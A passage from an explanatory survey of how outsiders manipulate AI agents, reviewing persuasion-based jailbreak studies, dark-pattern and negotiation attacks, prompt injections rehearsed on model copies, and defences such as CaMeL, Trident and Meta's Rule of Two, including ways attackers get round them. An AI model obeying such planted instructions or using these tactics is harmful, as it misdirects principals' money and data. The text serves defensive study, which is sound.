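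The trading simulation didn't test a deliberate attack of this kind, so the hotel case is an extrapolation. But it suggests that testing only the model that makes the final decision could give false reassurance. Restarting the booking model from the traveller's original request would remove the inherited drift, but also anything the first model had correctly learned about what the traveller wanted.

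## How does manipulating an agent differ from manipulating a person?

Con artists have long used forged letters, invented reviews and false claims of authority on people, and the same tricks sometimes work on AI agents. But an outsider can prepare an attack on an agent in ways that are impossible with a person, and the principal also has some unusual defences.

### Persuasion principles tested on models

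The psychologist Robert Cialdini groups the ways people win agreement under seven principles: authority, commitment to an earlier choice, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (what other people do) and unity (belonging to the same group). *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), by Meincke, Shapiro, Cialdini and colleagues, tested these principles on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The prompts asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug, requests it usually refuses. Each prompt that used a principle was paired with one that made the same request without it. For authority, one prompt claimed that a famous AI developer had promised the model's help, and the other credited the promise to someone who knew nothing about AI. Across 28,000 conversations, the principles raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

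A larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), asked three newer models that reason before answering (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) how to make six regulated substances. It ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in all. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It increased for all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

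| Principle | Insulting the user, GPT-4o mini (2025) | Making a regulated drug, three newer models (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% to 72% | 25% to 35% |
| Commitment | 19% to 100% | 47% to 83% |
| Liking | 28% to 50% | 19% to 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% to 23% | 24% to 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% to 85% | 54% to 63% |
| Social proof | 90% to 96% | 57% to 76% |
| Unity | 2% to 47% | 23% to 45% |

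The smaller increase in 2026 is only weak evidence that models had become harder to persuade, because both the request and the models had changed. The newer models' reasoning did sometimes mention that the user was trying to flatter them. The researchers had also picked substances that the models helped with only some of the time, so the wording of a request could affect the response.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers expressed each principle, so the table isn't a ranking of the principles either. Knowledge at Wharton's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* describes one comparison in which Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% when the person asking changed from a stranger to "your sister".

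The technique with the largest effect in the follow-up was commitment, in which the researchers first got the model to answer an easier, related request. Psychologists attribute this effect in people to a wish to be consistent. A model might instead be continuing the pattern of a conversation in which it has just answered a similar question, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models pick up social habits from human text, and that training then rewards them for being polite and cooperative.

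These experiments tested jailbreaking, in which users ask for forbidden help, rather than outsiders redirecting an agent. The web-agent benchmark TRAP comes closer, but all its attacks used a persuasion principle, so it can't show how much the persuasion added.

### Where the parallel with people fails

The door-in-the-face technique, one of the best-known ways to influence people, has opposite effects on different models. Someone makes a large request, gets refused and then asks for something smaller. In the original field experiment, this raised agreement to the smaller request from 16.7% to 50.0%. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested the technique on nine models with 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about an institution, such as which one in a group best fits an allegation. The large request asked the model to rank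 the whole group, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed.

After refusing the large request, Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller one 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. Three other Anthropic models also complied more often, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 29.8% to 13.8%, although all seven of Cialdini's principles had made it more compliant. Starting with a harmless question instead of the large request lowered compliance in all nine models, so an earlier exchange alone doesn't explain the gains.

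The gains also disappeared when Jordan used requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks. Many of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Opus 5 became 13.3 percentage points less likely to comply with the benchmark requests. An outsider therefore can't assume that a technique backed by decades of evidence from people will work on a particular model, or that it will work on the same model with a different request.

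Results from longer exchanges are mixed too. *Open source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks* describes a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority figure tells the participant to give someone increasingly strong shocks. Most of the 11 open models reached or came close to the highest level before refusing. When the Brazilian company Maritaca AI had larger models try to persuade one another to write essays against the scientific consensus, the models often succeeded with climate denial and flat-earth claims, but hardly ever with Holocaust denial.

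### Are agents easier to fool?

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's site, calls current models "far more gullible than people". It gives flattery and false urgency as examples of tricks that work on models but wouldn't fool a child. Testing that claim requires giving people and agents the same task, which the Cialdini experiments didn't do.

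Two studies used dark patterns to compare agents with people. Dark patterns are website designs that steer visitors into choices they didn't mean to make, such as a pre-ticked box for travel insurance. *DECEPTICON* (2025) gave 200 people, who weren't warned about the designs, the same tasks as a set of web agents. The dark patterns worked on people 31.0% of the time in one set of tasks and 33.4% in the other, and on agents more than 70% of the time in both. Larger models and those with more reasoning ability were more susceptible.

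*SusBench* (2025) tested 29 people and five agents and found that the two groups avoided dark patterns about equally well. Most of the agents avoided between 62.4% and 66.0% of the patterns, so these designs fooled them about as often as *DECEPTICON*'s designs fooled people. The two studies' results therefore differ mainly for agents. A gap as wide as the one in *DECEPTICON* would probably have shown up even in a sample as small as 29 people. The choice of agents and designs probably explains much of the difference, and both studies are too old to establish how today's models compare with people.

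Designers developed dark patterns to exploit human habits, so testing agents with them measures how agents respond to tricks meant for people. An attacker who only wants to fool agents can use text that no person would take seriously.

### Whimsical strategies

In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft Research looked for such text. When they asked a language model for bargaining tricks, it produced familiar ones, such as opening with an extreme offer. They then gave a model 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects ranging from negotiation to neural networks, and had it base about 12 tactics on each, for a total of roughly 30,000. In one, the buyer claimed that a mathematical fault in its payment software stopped it from paying more. Others invoked invented treaties or emergencies.

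A buyer agent running on GPT-5 used these tactics on a seller with ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to the seller. The buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8, so any price between $4 and $8 left both better off. The researchers counted a loss whenever the seller accepted less than $4 a bean. As the seller, GPT-5 made no losing sales in 1,000 negotiations when the buyer didn't use the tactics. When the buyer did, GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%.

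GPT-5's increase is small but probably real. If it normally made losing sales 0.5% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 negotiations would be under 1%. The figure for Qwen3-4B is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues don't give its loss rate without the tactics. The set-up also makes it easy to sell at a loss by mistake. A seller trying to clear its stock may accept the buyer's whole $30 for ten beans, which is only $3 each, without being influenced by any story about treaties.

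The researchers also did not try the tactics on people. They assert that a human would dismiss these tactics with a single sentence, and that a human seller would have ignored the journalists who tricked the Wall Street Journal's vending machine. Both claims are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

Huang and colleagues suspect that models learn to resist the tricks that work on people, because people wrote the training text and judged what counted as a threat, and that this leaves models vulnerable to strange tricks. In their negotiations, the models resisted familiar tactics such as appeals to authority. Such tactics did work in the Cialdini experiments, but the tasks were different. A seller that knows a bean is worth $4 can check any story against that number, while a model deciding whether to answer a borderline question has no such figure.

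A loss rate of 0.5% across thousands of different tactics is also weak evidence of how dangerous the best tactic is, and an attacker would use the best one. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the winning tactics worked when repeated, which would show whether GPT-5 had a few serious weaknesses or made rare mistakes at random.

### Rehearsing on a copy

Someone writing a hotel page to mislead travellers' agents can buy access to the same model the agents use, test hundreds of versions on it and publish the one that works best. A con artist who tries a story on a shopkeeper may learn something from the refusal, but that shopkeeper is now suspicious and the next one is a different person.

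OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) shows how effective rehearsal can be. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses in the agent that operates its Atlas browser. The attacker sends a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft, and can repeat the process several times before choosing a final version. One of the resulting emails led an agent that was supposed to write an out-of-office reply to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

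Outsiders can't rehearse an attack quite so well, because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's full reasoning. They also usually don't know the traveller's exact request, what the agent has saved from earlier trips or which safeguards surround the model, so an attack that worked in rehearsal may fail on the traveller's agent. Open models are easier to rehearse on because attackers can run them on their own machines, where nobody is watching.

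An attacker can reuse a successful attack on every copy of the agent. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a malicious email that worked on ChatGPT in 50% of tests when the user made one particular request. Every user who made a similar request would have faced a similar risk. People differ from one another much more than copies of an agent do, so a scammer has to send a story to many people to find the few who believe it.

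An attack that works on one company's model is less certain to work on another's. The door-in-the-face technique helped with Opus 5 on the same questions where it backfired with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an outsider would need to test an attack on each model separately. Different models do make some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 350 models, reports that on one leaderboard two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Larger, more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. These were ordinary mistakes, however, rather than responses to attacks.

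### Memory, and looking up from the page

People remember who has cheated them. The essay on Schneier on Security lists this as one layer of human defence, along with workplace procedures and an "interruption reflex" that makes people stop when something feels wrong. An agent that starts each task afresh doesn't remember earlier attempts to manipulate it, so an outsider who fails can try again a minute later without being recognised.

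Memory can also help a model resist manipulation. Jordan cites research in which attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time in conversations that began with a refusal, down from 54.7%. The comparison is observational, and models may refuse at the start mainly when a request is easy to recognise as harmful. It still suggests why an attacker might prefer to start a new conversation than try again in the old one.

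But remembering doesn't always protect the agent. Opus 5 became more compliant when its own refusal was still in the conversation, and the newsroom's vending agent gave in after 140 messages. People have a similar weakness. In "pig butchering" investment frauds, a scammer befriends the victim over a long time, and the victim's memory of that friendship makes the eventual request for money more believable.

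An agent also has trouble finding out who is speaking. *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude "typically can't verify who it is speaking with". A hotel receptionist can look at the person making a demand or ask a colleague in the next room. The traveller's agent receives text, and can find out more only with the tools its developers have provided, such as a search engine or a way to message the traveller.

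This difference shrinks when people communicate at a distance. The same Schneier essay describes a man who telephoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, claimed to be a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. Those managers could have hung up and called the police station. An agent with a separate channel to its principal could similarly check a request, but this would help only if the agent used the channel and acted on the answer. In the newsroom, the supervising agent asked for confirmation of the forged board minutes but gave in anyway.

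### What a defender can do with a copy

Being able to copy an agent also helps its defenders. After its automated attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained a new version of the Atlas agent to resist them and gave it to every user. A company that trains its staff to spot phishing can't make them all learn the same lesson overnight. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that the updated agent recognised the resignation email and asked the user what to do. Retraining can therefore fix a known weakness, though an outsider may be practising a different attack by then.

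Operators can also log everything an agent reads and does. A scam victim may misremember the conversation or be too embarrassed to report it, while a log preserves the exact page that misled the agent. OpenAI uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards, and copies real attackers' methods in its own tests. Operators can therefore learn from earlier attempts even when their agents don't remember them. Software can also limit what an agent can do, however persuasive the text it reads.

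An operator also has the advantage of being able to run an agent twice on exactly the same input, whereas a person who hears a sales pitch again remembers the first time. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the second run may turn out differently. An attack that works half the time will fool both of two fresh runs only a quarter of the time, and an operator who compares them will often notice a disagreement. The second run adds little against an attack that works 95% of the time, because that attack will fool both runs about 90% of the time.

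The operator could instead remove the hotel's page before the second run and see whether the agent still chooses that hotel. This would show whether the page influenced the choice, but not whether the influence was improper, since a genuine notice that the conference had moved should also change the booking.

### The agent is deceived, but the principal loses

Definitions of manipulation usually concern what someone does to a person's mind. Askell and Carlsmith define it as influencing someone's beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". They define deception separately as trying to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening.

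*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether chatbots manipulate their users, similarly defines manipulation as strategic, covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses rational deliberation. It credits this definition to Carroll and others (2023), whose criteria for manipulation it lists as incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

The idea of bypassing deliberation fits the hidden instruction to book the most expensive suite. The agent treats it as an order and doesn't consider whether a suite would suit the traveller. The idea also explains why an honest price cut isn't manipulation, even though it changes what the agent books. It fits false information less well. An agent that books across town because of a false notice may have reasoned well from what it read, so in Askell and Carlsmith's terms the hotel has deceived it rather than manipulated it, though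 goal manipulation includes both.

The definition doesn't account for cases where the outsider misleads the agent but the traveller ends up in the wrong hotel. The traveller may never have seen the page, in which case nobody has interfered with their reasoning. It is also unclear whether the manipulation counts as covert, since a line hidden from human visitors is still visible to the agent, which has to read it for the attack to work.

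Tricking a human employee can also harm someone other than the person deceived. OpenAI gives the example of a customer-support worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. If a customer falsely claims that a refund never arrived and the worker believes it, the employer loses money. Similarly, a stockbroker who acts on a false rumour can lose a client's money. But the worker and the broker may also lose their jobs or reputations, so they have a personal reason to be careful. An AI agent has no job to lose, so any caution has to come from its training and instructions.

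Being deceived can also make an employee less blameworthy, and Askell and Carlsmith likewise count it as relevant to how responsible Claude is for a harm. That may be fair to the agent, but the traveller has still lost the money.

One could define the wrong entirely by its effect on the principal, as interference with the traveller's control over their own money and plans. An advantage of this definition is that it doesn't depend on whether a language model has any rational agency to bypass. But then persuading an agent with a dishonest argument would be the same kind of act as breaking into its software or moving a road sign. A fuller definition would have to cover both how the outsider influenced the agent and whether the principal would have accepted that kind of influence.

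### Is prompt injection a scam or a software flaw?

OpenAI calls prompt injection "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI". In security, social engineering means deceiving people into handing over information or access. In its December 2025 post on Atlas, OpenAI said that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved.

OpenAI's March 2026 post makes the fullest case for comparing the manipulation of agents to the manipulation of people. Early prompt injections were bare commands. As models became less likely to obey them, attackers disguised them as ordinary business. One email that worked half the time posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and claimed that the assistant was already authorised to process employee data. Filters seldom catch such messages because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without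 the necessary context. OpenAI therefore advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed, and to place the same controls on an agent as they would on a human in the same job.

The Decoder argues that OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams is misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, and people can learn to resist them. Prompt injection works because language models can't reliably separate a user's instructions from an attacker's, a technical flaw that is the developer's job to fix. In its view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

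The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agrees with The Decoder about the cause. It prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them.

But the agency doesn't expect developers to remove the flaw. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls the attacks a residual risk that no product can fully eliminate, and The Record reports that the traditional remedies for confused deputies don't apply to language models. So even if the cause is technical, as The Decoder says, OpenAI can still be right to plan for attacks that get through.

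OpenAI's best reply is that separating instructions from data wouldn't stop attacks that use false facts, and those attacks are ordinary scams. The March post also gives most of the responsibility to developers, who have to build the limits. But the complaint about users has some basis, since OpenAI advises them in the December post to restrict which accounts the agent can reach and to check its requests for confirmation carefully.

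The best reply to OpenAI is that controls designed for human staff may be too weak for agents. Suppose a shop lets each support worker refund up to $100 per customer. It can tolerate some fraud because different workers fall for different stories and warn each other about repeated ones. If one story works on every copy of a support agent, 10,000 people could use it in an afternoon and collect $1 million without any refund exceeding the limit. The shop would also need to limit total refunds across all copies.

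## Can the system around the agent keep the goal fixed?

When ordinary software enforces a cap on refunds, an agent can't exceed it, however persuasive the customer is. Some security researchers want to protect an agent's whole goal in the same way. They assume that outsiders will sometimes fool the model, so they design the system around it to let only the principal's words determine which actions are possible.

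In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they deliberately design agents that can't do arbitrary tasks.

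### One model plans, another reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. A planning model receives the principal's request and can use tools. Text from outside goes only to a reading model, which has no tools.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, develops this idea into a working system. Suppose the principal says, "Send the report to Ana, whose address is in the meeting notes." The planning model sees only this request and descriptions of the tools. From them it writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python, roughly like this:

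```
notes   = find_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reading_model("What is Ana's email address?", notes)
report  = find_file("report")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. At the second line, it gives the notes to the reading model, which must reply with text in the form of an email address. The interpreter stores the reply as `address`, and the planning model never sees it.

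The interpreter also tags every value with the sources it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A new value inherits the tags of whatever went into it, so `address` counts as coming from the meeting notes.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against rules written in advance. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the rules for a similar request. The agent may always fetch an email, but may send one only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

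### A planted order and a false address

Suppose an outsider edits the meeting notes to add an instruction to send the payroll file to another address. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this instruction also chooses the next action. In CaMeL, the model that reads the notes can only return an email address, even if the instruction fools it completely. The program has one sending step and no step that fetches the payroll file. The notes can't add one because the planning model finished writing the program before the notes were opened.

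The outsider could instead replace Ana's address with their own. The program then runs as written and sends the report to the outsider. The DeepMind researchers pointed out this flaw in Willison's original design, using the example of a request to send a document to a man called Bob. The rule about trusted recipients stops the attack because the false address came from the notes and isn't among the principal's known contacts.

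That rule blocks an address based on where it came from, even if the address is correct. If Ana is a new contact, her real address also comes only from the notes, so the rule blocks it too. The agent then has to ask the principal or leave the job unfinished.

The system could at least ask the user for missing information before the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues built a checker that examines the whole program before any of it runs. It can trace the path from the notes to the recipient, reject the program and return the path to the planning model for repair. But a repair can't supply a trusted address if none exists. COBRA, the system in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), therefore asks the user for a missing security-critical value while it is still planning.

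The tags on who may read a file can also help when an outsider changes which file a request refers to. If the principal asks for "the report Ana mentioned in the notes", an outsider can change the notes to name the payroll file. A rule can stop the agent from sending a file to anyone who isn't on that file's list of readers, but only if somebody has set up the list correctly. If the principal asks for a summary of the notes, an outsider can change what Ana reads in the summary without breaking any rule about files or recipients.

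### Results on AgentDojo

Most of these designs report results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a bank account, a Slack workspace and a travel service. It has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals, and plants the attacker's instructions in the tools' output. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL originally stopped nearly all the attacks while keeping task performance comparable.

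Later tests confirmed CaMeL's security but found a much larger drop in completed tasks. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a successor to CaMeL, ran CaMeL on 909 attacked cases with each of two models, and no attack succeeded. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 42.3% of the tasks without attacks, compared with 82.5% for an agent with no defence. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 46.4% and 86.6%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL again stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

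The rules account for much of this loss. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its rules. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the tasks without the rules and 37.5% with them. Some of these tasks require a payment based on a file's contents, which a strict rule about untrusted sources forbids.

The rules stopped few attacks in return. Across the two models that Garby and colleagues tested, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the rules off, and none of those that ran to completion succeeded with them on. This doesn't make the rules worthless, because AgentDojo seldom tests the false address they are meant to catch. Most of its attacks are orders, which the fixed plan already stops.

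AgentDojo also can't measure how much protection CaMeL adds to a strong model. Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 909 attacks with no defence, so on that test CaMeL reduced usefulness by 40 percentage points without preventing any successful attacks. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed. CaMeL guarantees that no text can add a step to the agent's plan, even if the attacker adapts, and this is the main reason to accept the loss of usefulness.

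### Gaps in the guarantee

An outsider who can't add a step may still choose between the steps already in the plan. Suppose the principal tells the agent to send the report to Ana, or to her deputy if Ana is on leave. The plan has to include both steps, so an outsider can send the report to the deputy by adding a false line to the notes saying that Ana is on leave.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for everything that might appear there. Its programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and about half of each program never ran. In one example of what the paper calls branch steering, an advertisement was disguised as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because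 the plan included dismissing cookie notices. Rules are hard to write for such agents because the same click can log in to a site or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

Decisions can also leak secrets that the tags are meant to protect. A program that emails someone only when a bank balance is high reveals something about the balance, whatever the email contains. CaMeL blocks the simple version of this leak, but Garby and colleagues found an indirect version that it doesn't block. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs that a planted instruction can't add a tool call to an agent split in this way. It also proves that tags which follow data but ignore decisions aren't enough for every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this gap, but those proofs don't cover that mode.

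Connecting several protected agents can undo the protection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) linked three agents that each ran CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The coordinating agent included text from the database in the sentence it sent to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole sentence as a request from its principal, so it made an instruction planted in the database part of its plan and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

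The repair by Peters-Gill and colleagues makes agents pass instructions and data to one another separately, and keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. They tested it with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran its own CaMeL, and 0% with the repair.

### Three looser designs

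A developer can keep the plan fixed without using two models. In the plan-then-execute design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. If the principal asks it to send today's schedule to a boss called John Doe, the list has one call to read the calendar and one to email John. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the content of the email.

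This works less well for Ana, because the agent doesn't know her address when it makes the list. It has to fill in the recipient after reading the notes, so the false address gets through. Still, fixing the plan in advance stops many attacks. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of AgentDojo's 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needed a tool call or file that the plan would never include.

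OpenAI lets the agent replan as it reads, and concentrates on dangerous combinations. In its source-and-sink analysis, an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (an ability that is dangerous in the wrong context). The meeting notes are a source, and sending email is a sink. Developers look for places where the two combine and put a safeguard there.

One such safeguard in ChatGPT, called Safe Url, is designed to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. Just opening a link can do this, since the link's address can contain the stolen text. When Safe Url detects a leak, ChatGPT either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says its training stops most of these attacks before Safe Url is needed, but doesn't report how many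 of the rest Safe Url catches. Safe Url wouldn't help the traveller whose agent books the wrong hotel, because an ordinary booking reveals no secret.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler to apply. It lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If the job requires all three, the agent must have supervision, such as a person's approval.

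The agent probably needs all three to send Ana the report, since it reads notes that others can edit, handles a private file and sends email. One of Meta's remedies is to let the agent email only trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. This is close to the CaMeL rule that stops the false address. For a travel agent, Meta suggests asking the user to confirm every reservation or payment. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm without looking, and that its rule isn't meant to stop less serious results such as misinformation in an agent's answer.

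The four designs differ in which of the five routes to an agent's goal they close.

| Design | Routes it closes | What an outsider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed before reading | Authority and instruction, as ways to add an action | Change the details of a planned action |
| CaMeL with rules | Authority and instruction, as ways to add an action or break a rule | Supply false facts that satisfy the rules, or choose a branch |
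| OpenAI's sources and sinks | None, but it limits leaks by every route | Misdirect a purchase that reveals no secret |
| Meta's Rule of Two | All five if the agent reads only trusted text, otherwise none | Mislead the agent's answers or the person who approves its actions |

CaMeL only partly prevents manipulation through meaning and wishes. The developer tells the planning model what each tool does, so an outsider can't redefine a tool for it as the winning player did with Freysa. A web page also can't turn the traveller's 200-euro limit into a rough guide, because the limit is already in the program. But if the program uses the reading model to identify which hotels are near the conference, or which one this traveller would like best, the page can influence the answer.

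### When the email has to decide

All of this assumes that the planning model can make a plan from the principal's words alone. If the principal says "Do what Ana's email asks", the model can't plan the steps because it isn't allowed to read the email.

One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's planning model sometimes got round the restrictions on it by writing a program with a branch for each tool, so that some branch would carry out whatever instructions the file contained. This defeats the purpose because, although the plan came entirely from the principal's request, anyone who could write in the file could choose the actions when the rules were off.

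Rules based on provenance don't solve this either, because the principal has told the agent to follow instructions from that source. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planning model can mark individual pieces of outside data as trusted. Attackers succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the task was to pay a bill as a text file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks they were trying to stop. A provenance rule could prevent this attack only by blocking every payment that a file requests, including legitimate ones.

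Few requests are as open as that, but many depend partly on what the agent reads in outside text. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes. *Trident* uses a looser definition from earlier work, which gives 20. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning and all contain a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page asking the customer to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in their main comparison. Without a defence, three of those models completed between 52% and 60%. The zero is a worst case, because Li and colleagues designed the tasks to expose this weakness and told the agents not to ask for confirmation.

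A fixed plan also can't respond to new information. If the notes say that Ana has left the project and nobody should send her anything, CaMeL sends the report anyway unless the planning model included a check for this in the plan. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, add that even ordinary errors, such as missing software, can break a fixed plan. They argue that agents have to replan, but that any model judging whether a change is safe should see only narrow, structured information. They would leave ambiguous cases to a person, because even a perfect model can't know which emails a particular user considers urgent.

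### Letting a little of the text through

*Trident* tries to give outside text a limited influence on the plan. Its planning model still can't read the text, but it can query a second model that reads the text and can only answer from a fixed list of options. A third model writes the rules for the task from the principal's request, the administrator's standing rules and the tool descriptions. It never receives the outside text, so that text can't loosen the rules.

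In the main example, a manager forwards a caterer's email and the user asks the agent to handle any request in it. The planning model checks whether the email contains an invoice and which of three approved suppliers sent it. The agent may make one payment of up to $5,000, and only to the account in that supplier's own record, so a line in the email announcing new bank details has no effect. The agent does take the amount from the email, so the email can still inflate the bill, but only up to the cap and only for the benefit of an approved supplier.

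Trident measures the influence of outside text in bits. A question with n possible answers counts as log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no question counts as 1 bit and a choice among three suppliers as about 1.58. The success or failure of an action also gives the agent information, which Trident counts separately. If β is the limit in bits on answers and σ the limit on this feedback, an outsider can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible actions, provided everything else stays the same.

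The proof is sound, but the bound is loose at the settings that real tasks seem to need. On *Trident*'s own benchmark, a typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, and a total of 30 bits allows more than a billion sequences. *Trident* acknowledges that even one bit can be enough to do harm if one of the two permitted actions is harmful. It also acknowledges that the limits never took effect in its main tests, where the protection came from the rules, users' approval and hiding the text.

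Trident still performed much better than CaMeL. The benchmark has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them part of the plan depends on outside text. CaMeL completed fewer than 10% of these tasks, often because its rules blocked a legitimate action that depended on outside text. With attacks present, Trident completed between 54% and 74%, depending on the model. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every approval request that showed the attacker's action. If the user approved everything, up to 4.8% of attacks succeeded, and an attack designed specifically against Trident raised this to 10.0%.

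The three tasks worded like "do what this email says" remained the most vulnerable. Attacks on them succeeded in 14% to 28% of runs when the user approved everything. Three tasks are too few for a precise figure, but Ma and colleagues found the same pattern with requests that left the instructions entirely to an email.

### Is the guarantee worth the lost tasks?

When an agent fails a task under CaMeL, it usually stops, and the principal has to send the report or pay the bill themselves. A successful attack can lose the principal's money. An accountant might accept a system that leaves half the invoices for a human to handle if it never pays a stranger. The traveller probably wouldn't, because a wrong booking is often refundable and an agent that fails half the time is hardly worth having.

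The answer also depends on the model inside the system. With GPT-4.1 and attacks present, *Trident* found that an undefended agent completed 56.9% of AgentDojo's tasks while attackers succeeded 34.1% of the time. With CaMeL, the agent completed 46.4% of tasks and every attack failed. That tradeoff was worthwhile for GPT-4.1 but not for Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every attack without a defense. *Trident* used older models because the latest ones resist the benchmark's attacks, so its results don't show how much these designs would help the best agents of late 2026.

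The designs may reduce task completion less as models become more capable. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without its rules on a set of industrial tasks, and it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. A better planner accounts for more of what might happen and writes programs that fail less often, but even a perfect one can't predict what Ana's email will ask for.

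Keeping the goal fixed is therefore most practical where the principal can state the steps in advance and a mistake would be serious. Freysa would have suited this approach well because its developers never wanted it to release the money. A plan made from their words alone would have contained no transfer, and none of the 482 messages could have added one. The newsroom's vending agent is much harder to protect this way because it was supposed to respond to its customers. A plan for running a shop has to include changing prices, and a customer with a good enough story could still have persuaded the reading model that snacks should be free that day. A minimum price, enforced by ordinary software, would have protected more of the stock.

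## How can an action be checked against what the principal wanted?

Before an agent pays for a hotel room, a check could test whether the traveller authorised the payment, whether the room fits the traveller's request, or whether the request still reflects what the traveller wants. A booking can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a forged message from the employer can lead the agent to book a suitable room that nobody authorised. An authorised payment can be for a room on the wrong side of town. A room can also match the request exactly but no longer be needed because the organisers cancelled the conference that morning.

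Ordinary software can answer most questions about authorisation. A person or another model has to judge whether a room suits the request, and only the traveller knows whether they still want what they asked for.

### What the traveller signs

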